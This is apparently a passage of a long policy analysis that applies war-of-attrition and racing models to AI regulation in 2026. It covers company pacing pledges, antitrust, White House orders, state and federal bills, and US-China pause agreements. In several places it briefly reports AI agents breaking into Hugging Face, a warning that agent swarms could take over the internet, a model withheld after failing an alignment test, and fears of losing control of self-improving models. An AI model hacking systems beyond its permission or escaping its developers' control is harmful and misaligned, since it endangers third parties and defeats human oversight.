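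Gan does not ask whether the Accord will bring binding rules closer. It might, if the audits prove a nuisance and the companies come to prefer a settled law. But if the Accord mainly helps politicians answer the criticism that they are doing nothing, delay becomes politically easier and binding rules will come later. On the day of the Accord, Johnson promised not to legislate, which fits this more pessimistic reading, though he was in no hurry to legislate before the Accord either.

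Offering a partial measure can also be a tactic. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a contest in which a player can give up part of the prize and keep contesting the rest, as a government might meet some of a protest movement's demands. This helps the player only if it weakens the rival's will to fight more than the player's own. It never helps when both sides value every part of the prize equally, as with a sum of money. It can help when the sides care about different parts, and they may then fight a smaller contest over the rest. If audits are a small burden to the companies and matter a good deal to legislators, a company that opposes limits on speed would benefit from offering audits early.

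### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI

The fixed burden share is unrealistic, but the argument does not depend on it. Congress could change who bears the cost of a safety rule by exempting small developers or paying for the testing itself. Hsieh (2000), in *Bargaining over reform*, let the two sides bargain over the shares and found that delay could still occur. With or without bargaining, a group shows that it is tough by holding out. Katayama (2008), in *Delay in Fiscal Reform*, compared bargaining with the fixed-share model and found that the sides agree sooner on average when they bargain, provided that they are patient or that the fixed shares would have been very unequal. The fixed-share model therefore probably overstates the delay over an AI rule whose terms are open to negotiation.

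The assumption that each group acts as one is more troublesome, and Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the groups' internal organization. AI companies compete with one another and lobby for different rules. In Washington, Thune, Johnson and Trump disagreed, so nobody could concede on behalf of the government. Alesina and Drazen note that with more than two groups, those left after the first concession might begin a second contest over the remaining costs, but they did not explore this harder problem. AI may well be such a case, because if one company accepted strict testing, its rivals and several governments would still have to settle who did the rest.

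The model's hardest assumption to defend is that everyone knows the remedy, in this case that higher taxes will close the deficit. Rodrik contrasts economic reforms, on which economists had largely converged by the 1990s, with problems such as health care and global warming, where people are unsure of the right solution. When people are unsure, they oppose a reform because they think it is the wrong one or suspect that it only redistributes money.

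People can agree that AI needs rules but disagree about which ones, as they do with health care and global warming. The range of proposals in Congress shows this disagreement. Some delay may also be sensible if the parties use the time to find out which tests work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a party is honestly unsure or stalling.

Sturzenegger (2026), in *Front-Loaded Stabilizations*, disputes the premise that reform is a burden. He is a minister in Javier Milei's government in Argentina, and he contributed to this literature in the 1990s. In its first full month in office, the government cut spending by about 5% of national income. By his account, taxes and inflation fell, poverty dropped sharply and the government won the mid-term elections. He concludes that reform benefits most people quickly, and that delay comes from privileged groups who block it to protect their income.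 He is judging his own government's programme, in one country that had been close to hyperinflation, and some groups still lose in his account. But his argument also offers a rival explanation for delay in AI regulation. If a safety rule would benefit nearly everyone but hurt a few companies and investors, ordinary lobbying could delay it without any war of attrition.

In the model, delay must also hurt a group enough for it to concede. If θ + ½ is less than α, living with the deficit hurts a group less than conceding would, so it never concedes. Alesina and Drazen suggest that this may have happened in France in the 1930s, when the budget crisis came without high inflation and lasted until the Second World War.

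Some AI companies may benefit from delay, because they earn money while the frontier stays unregulated. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow as their technology advances, until a disaster wipes out both. While the danger is small compared with the extra profit, each firm continues whatever the other does, so a war of attrition cannot start. Once the danger is large enough, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too. If a firm takes time to find out that its rival has stopped, each wants to stop second, and a war of attrition follows. Companies that profit from delay can therefore still end up in such a standoff, as long as they believe that the danger to themselves is serious.

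A government may also see delay as a benefit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a doctrine under which states should put off regulating AI until they have an unassailable lead, on the grounds that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than early oversight would. The doctrine assumes that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow companies down significantly, and that being first makes a country safer overall. The paper questions whether the evidence supports any of these assumptions. For a government that accepts them, delay has no cost in the model's sense, so waiting longer will not make it concede.

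## Why do AI companies not simply adopt the rules they ask for?

An AI company can follow most safety rules without a law. If its managers think everyone should wait two months before using a new model in research, they can make their own staff wait. Anthropic is the best case for studying why companies stop short of this, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written two essays on what he wants the law to require and what the company will do without one.

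In September 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI models had been speeding up the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

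1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei thought that parts of this were legally difficult and needed government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. It also announced further steps that Anthropic would take alone.

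| Step | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants from governments | What waits for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Committed in September, and evaluators have started work | The same access at every frontier company | Nothing |
| A wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen | For now, anything beyond 14 days |
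| Slower training | Put off its next model by at least six weeks | Pacing of every frontier company | Shared limits on the rate of progress |
| Dealing with China | Nothing | Talks on safety, and continued controls on chip exports | An agreement between governments |

The 14 days in the second row are a rough measure of the delay Anthropic will accept on its own, and are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investors, who press AI companies to release models that keep them competitive. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

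The training delay is the more substantial step. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No company had been willing in September to name a model that would arrive later, but Anthropic had done so by the end of November.

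### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an unsigned critical account, quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". By this account, Anthropic will now pause only if its leadership judges that the company leads the race and that the danger is material.

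The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might revise its main commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the revision removed a burden that Anthropic would have had to bear alone, and replaced it with a judgment about where its rivals stood.

Anthropic took the same position on a global scale in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far AI already speeds up its own development. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The steps Anthropic took alone in the autumn were smaller than the pause it had once promised, but unlike that promise, they took effect.

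### OpenAI's reply

Sam Altman matched the evaluator commitment on the day of Amodei's first essay, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A rival in a war of attrition would instead have left Anthropic to bear the burden it had agreed to take on.

Amodei explains such matching as a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own firm's recruitment, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but OpenAI's quick reply fits it. A company that admits inspectors gains an advantage over its rivals, such as a better reputation with recruits and customers, so it has less reason to wait for another company to go first.

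Three days later Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). In June the company had argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In October Altman disclosed that OpenAI had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed an internal test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). The remark appears in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of a Politico interview. Holding back a model shows some restraint, but it is not the same as training the next one more slowly.

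### Permission to slow down together

Companies that do not want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but in the United States this is legally risky. The Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to develop a product more slowly can look like a cartel's agreement to produce less of it. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

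Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows more leadership.

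Four consumers had meanwhile sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They allege harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public statements of support do not prove an agreement, and the plaintiffs may well lose. Even so, the suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to object when its chief executive wants to praise a rival's restraint.

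Antitrust law makes the most useful kind of promise legally risky. A company can slow down alone without making an agreement with a rival, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby for a statute. Promising to wait 60 days if a rival does the same carries far more legal risk, although it would relieve each company's fear of slowing down alone.

How much antitrust law explains is disputed. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Antitrust law also does not stop Anthropic from adopting a 60-day wait by itself, so something else must account for the 14 days.

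### A race does not end when one side slows

In a war of attrition, a concession ends the standoff and the monthly losses that come with it. But if one AI company slows its training, the standoff continues. The company loses ground for as long as it stays slow, and its rivals can use the time to overtake it.

A company's lead also limits how much safety it can gain by pausing alone. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next. If it stops for six weeks, the frontier stands still for six weeks and the lead halves. After three months the rival catches up, and the frontier then moves at the rival's speed even if the first company keeps waiting. A company in second place cannot hold back the frontier by stopping. Anthropic made this argument in June, when it conceded that pausing alone would be easier than a coordinated pause but said it would mostly hand the lead to whoever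 kept going (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*).

So the companies' everyday conduct looks more like a race than a war of attrition, though some may still slow down. The model in *Racing to Ruin*, which could produce a war of attrition between AI firms, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. The same authors later studied firms that can change speed at any time, which is closer to a six-week delay. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such firms would restrain themselves without any government.

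### When racing firms slow down

The model has four parts.

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing firm.
- While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, the risk grows, or at least never falls, as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
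- A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Its own progress therefore raises its profit by more than the rival's progress lowers it.

Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g, with no risk, while racing takes them above it. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing for ever the same value to a firm as it has in the model.

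If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because it gains from its own extra progress and loses from the rival's. When the effective hazard is below that figure, racing is more profitable even after accounting for the risk of disaster, and neither firm will pace for long. A firm that slows while its rival races loses more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because it gives up its own progress and still suffers from the rival's. Racing is therefore the best response to a racing rival until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

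The table gives the two cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the middle region both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and a firm that starts slightly ahead, level with the safety threshold. If the firm races, its future is worth 0.345 times its starting rate of profit. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, the figure is 0.370. If the rival keeps racing instead, the firm has given up its lead and the figure is 0.340, lower than if it had raced.

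On these numbers, slowing down is worth the risk if the firm thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will slow down too. The potential loss is small because the firm's lead was small, and a company with a large lead would have more to lose. The numbers are only illustrative, but a short trial of restraint, like Anthropic's delay, may make commercial sense for a firm that has some hope of being followed.

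When the danger is above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if the frontier starts too far above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth with disaster possible throughout. Companies that put off pacing may therefore find later that they no longer want to do it.

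The model leaves out important factors. It has only two firms, while the real frontier has several, and one firm racing would be enough to undo the others' restraint. In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment. The model's firms also count only their own losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses too.

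### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use their models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that races secretly during the lag can build a lead before its rival is able to respond, so a longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

Pacing fails in the low region and survives in the high region, however long the lag. In the middle region it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9 beyond the threshold, pacing can survive a lag of at most about 0.6 units of time, or about seven months if the unit is a year. Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies.

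Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag if they reported on models that the public had not yet seen. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to pace, and Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress need no contract, because each knows that the other will race if it does. Embedding evaluators, the easiest step in Amodei's plan, might therefore allow some restraint even without the antitrust waiver, provided that the evaluators may publish what they find. Altman supports outside testing but insists that testers respect confidentiality agreements, according to Huxiu. If those agreements cover the capabilities of unreleased models, the evaluators will do little to reassure rivals.

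### Rushing, or letting a rival go first

Companies also choose when to release a model they have already built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or later. The system may be unsafe and cause a catastrophe, and the firm would pay for only part of the damage. If a firm deploys now, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if not. If it waits, it can run tests, but they are imperfect. The first firm to deploy wins a larger share of the market.

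Competition can lead two firms to deploy AI too early or to hold back too long. If tests are very accurate, the firms would do best together by testing first, but each may deploy early for fear of losing customers to the other. If tests are poor and the firms' systems are so alike that one firm's experience reveals the other's risk, each prefers to let its rival deploy first, so both may hold back when they would do better together by deploying. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to waiting for each other, and eventually neither would deploy even if they cooperated.

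The middle case resembles a war of attrition, but giving in means deploying first. The company that does so bears the risk and provides the information. The rush to deploy can explain why companies fail to adopt safety rules, but waiting for a rival cannot, because in this model it makes them more cautious.

Choi and colleagues find cases in which each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, which they call a race driven by fear of missing out. A rule that delayed both firms would leave both better off, so each could sincerely ask for it while continuing to rush. They also find that a firm's private incentives match society's when the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Where competition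 is the problem, liability alone is not enough, and they see a case for direct regulation.

### Arguing over the terms

The companies' argument about what the law should contain could still be a war of attrition. Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed strongly. He accepts limits and tests for frontier models but opposes licences for models one or two generations behind, even if some bad things happen as a result. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, with little room for pre-emption (federal law displacing state laws on the same subject).

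If one company accepted the other's terms, their dispute would end and Congress would face a more united industry. Each may hope that the other gives way first. This dispute is the only part of the companies' conduct that a concession would end, but it is also where they have the least control, because a president who opposes binding rules could reject the terms they agreed on.

### What delay costs the companies

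A company that profits from each month without a rule has no reason to concede, and Anthropic has much to gain from continuing as before. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, in a record-breaking debut. As the company prepared for the listing, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was $30 trillion. Its shares rose by about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not seem to regard the delay as a disaster.

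Delay does harm the companies in some ways. An accident can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Employees also put pressure on them, as when 1,386 at frontier companies signed a statement in favour of pacing in July, and a company that ignores its staff may lose them to a rival. In November METR, the nonprofit Anthropic had chosen to assess its models and safety practices, reported that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The faster the models improve, the sooner the company's managers have to worry about losing control of them.

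These costs are probably large enough to make companies want a rule and take modest steps, but they do not seem to be enough to make any of them accept a serious loss alone. Neither company has published how it weighs these costs against such a loss, so their conduct is the best evidence available.

### Is the call for rules sincere?

Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not police itself, especially when the leading company suggests it. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. A company about to sell shares might find that attractive even if it had no interest in safety. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had doubted Anthropic's motives in June, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

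A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for some of these rules. The waiting period would apply to a model significantly more capable than those before it. A company that was merely catching up could go on using its models for research, so the burden would fall mainly on the leader and narrow its lead. Amodei also opposes any weakening of the companies' legal liability and says that obeying a safety law should not shield them from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The waiver and the export controls, however, are consistent with wanting protection from competitors, since the waiver would let the largest firms limit competition among themselves and the export controls would hold back Chinese rivals.

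Mowshowitz has a different complaint: Anthropic says it must be near the front of the race to pull others towards better practices, but its presence there also makes them race harder. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy still works from behind, though less strongly. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes.

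The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone that point by 84 days. He argues that Anthropic should not make longer waits depend on its competitors, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

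The usual answer is that rivals would carry on and the world would be no safer. That is a good answer if stopping affects only frontier development. Häggström and other supporters of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) think the political effect matters as much as the delay. If a leading company shut down its most profitable work because it thought the danger too great, voters and legislators might take the warning more seriously than another essay. They might also conclude that the problem had solved itself, or turn to the company's competitors. Nobody has tried it, so both sides are guessing about the political effect.

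Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic's safety and security work is not ready by January. If the company does so while its rivals train new models, it will have accepted a competitive disadvantage that its rivals have not offset by delaying too. That would be much better evidence of sincerity than the first six weeks of the delay.

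## Why do governments wait for companies, and for one another?

Only governments can make the binding rules that AI companies ask for, but regulating has downsides for governments too. The White House has left the companies to do most of the safety work and to take the blame if it fails. Congress has let the states pass the first laws. The United States and China each risk giving the other the lead if it slows down first.

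### What the White House has asked for

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described it as a major change from a hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from another AI safety order prompted partly by Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The signed order asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

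*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the procedure. Federal agencies design classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. No agency can use the order to require a licence or advance approval.

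A voluntary scheme lets Washington avoid the blame that a binding rule could bring, whether for lost growth or for an accident. The companies bear any delay and most of that blame instead. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets.

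The administration has gone further than its order. By early July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. By December the White House was vetting new models before release. A Senate bill would require government approval for each release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

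Informal vetting is easy for officials because they need no vote in Congress, publish no standard that anyone could hold them to, and can stop whenever they like. It is less useful to a company that wants to slow down, because the company cannot be sure that officials will treat its rivals the same way next month. The vetting shows that the White House will restrain a company when it sees a danger, which suggests that the administration objects more to committing itself than to restraining companies.

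On 29 September Trump signed a second order, which tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A definition could help Congress later, since any law must specify what it covers, but the order imposes no safety duties on companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page Accord the same day, promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

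Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Each side could therefore believe that the other should act next. If Sacks was right, the companies had taken on the burden and Washington could stop there. Amodei was still waiting for a law, and the Accord's vague mention of future "laws or regulations" gave him some reason to hope for one.

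### Deadlines without a penalty

In October a White House task force on AI adopted a charter and began a 120-day assignment. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of his deputies is Andrew Ferguson, the antitrust official who had doubted the companies' sincerity.

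On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and none of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

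| Step | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Up to 30 days of government access before release | Federal agencies, which must set up the scheme |
| White House vetting | Approval before release | Companies in practice, though no statute requires it |
| September order | A new name for AI and a legal definition | Federal agencies |
| The Accord | Controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Nobody in law |
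| December deadlines | Dates for starting on the Accord's promises | Nobody in law |

The deadlines still have some force. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain itself to the press and perhaps to its investors. But a company can meet every date without delaying a model or publishing a result, so the dates make it easier to see who has started but do little to make anyone sacrifice more.

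### Congress and the states

States passed frontier AI laws before Congress did. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with similar duties. By July 2026 Illinois had added SB 315, which GRIP's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called the country's strongest framework for AI accountability and safety.

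Congress can wait for a state to pass the first law, and so avoid having to fight the industry over it or take the criticism if the definitions turn out to be bad. Other legislators can then copy what works. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that circulated in the House this summer, borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with those laws and shows what its drafters changed. For example, the draft covers only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and it counts some safety incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed.

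States can't fully substitute for a national government, because they cannot do everything it can. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that reports alone are not enough. If officials learn from a company's report that a catastrophe is imminent, they need legal authority to act at once, and SB 53 contains no emergency powers.

The longest fight has been over pre-emption. Some companies and their allies in Congress want pre-emption so that developers have one set of rules to follow, while state officials and safety groups want only a federal minimum. Its supporters have lost repeatedly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December negotiators kept pre-emption out of the annual defence bill. The same dispute has divided the parties over children's online safety, according to Tech Policy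 Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Trump then tried to block state AI laws himself with a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But an order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws after the White House sent Congress its own recommendations in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

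This is the closest of the three standoffs to a war of attrition. Many people on both sides want a federal law, but they disagree over who should give up what to get it. During the delay, each new state law adds to the companies' compliance work but gives safety groups some protection, so the safety groups can wait longer. Under this model, the supporters of pre-emption should therefore give in first.

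In July, the FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By December, none of the three main bills in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

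But it is weak evidence of a concession. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the bills may have changed because Democrats no longer needed Republican help to write them.

Most members of Congress cannot end the standoff either, because the leaders who schedule votes can hold up a bill even after its sponsors have compromised. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described as fast for Congress on any subject. But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for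 a vote on their bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Who would pay under the three bills

Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block a dangerous one. They differ in who does the work and who takes the risk.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
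|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main demand on developers | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before each release | Meeting government standards before internal use or release |
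| Limits on speed | Not a direct aim | Not a direct aim | The regulator may impose them |

FRONTIER requires the least of developers. Under MONITOR, a developer also bears the risk that approval comes late, which matters a lot when rivals are only months apart. SAFE moves the testing to the government, so taxpayers would fund the inspectors and officials would be accountable for any danger they missed. In return, it requires more of companies, which would be liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. OpenAI would probably have had to pay for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is close to the pacing that Amodei wants.

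SAFE would therefore narrow the gap between the harm delay does to a company and the harm it does to everyone else. It is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

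SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents concerned only the next six to twelve months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If those 18 months began on the day SAFE became law, most of its measures would take effect just as the period ended.

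A long lead time gives the regulator time to hire testers and write standards, and companies may object less to a burden that starts in 2028 because none of them knows who will be ahead by then. SAFE also reduces the problem by almost immediately giving the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders. But until the rest of the bill took effect, officials would have to decide when to use that power without the bill's inspectors and standards.

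### The United States and China

A hotline on which the two governments can warn each other about AI incidents requires little of either government and does not slow anyone's AI development, so neither has much to gain by waiting for the other to propose it. It can reduce the danger that one mistakes an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their strategic arms.

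Restraint is the burdensome step, and each government hopes the other will be the first to slow down and open its data centres to inspectors. As with the companies, a government that slows lets its rival catch up or pull ahead, so this is not a simple war of attrition. Gan models how long a government that slows has before that happens, and what a joint pause would need to last.

In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. At first, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, but not for a long time.

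In this model, some domestic safety rules can make the world more dangerous. Suppose the leader caps its monthly risk, or delays using each new AI system for research, as Amodei proposes. The leader's own probability of catastrophe falls. But these rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable, so a follower that is still racing can catch up at a dangerous stage, which raises the global probability of catastrophe. This gives the US government a respectable reason to wait for China, although the argument assumes that the follower keeps racing whatever the leader does.

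If two rival countries both pause frontier AI development, both gain, because the danger falls and neither loses ground to the other. But each would gain from advancing in secret. A country that cheats needs time to reach the level at which the frontier was paused, and its rival has to find out and respond before then. Monitoring can deter cheating if it is good enough, and each country will pay for it as long as it costs less than the country gains from the pause.

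A pause becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, it doubles every six months, even while development is on hold. A country with more chips can cheat faster, so catching up takes 12 months when the pause begins but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. Once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries, and the agreement can no longer hold.

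| Conditions during the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out matched safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

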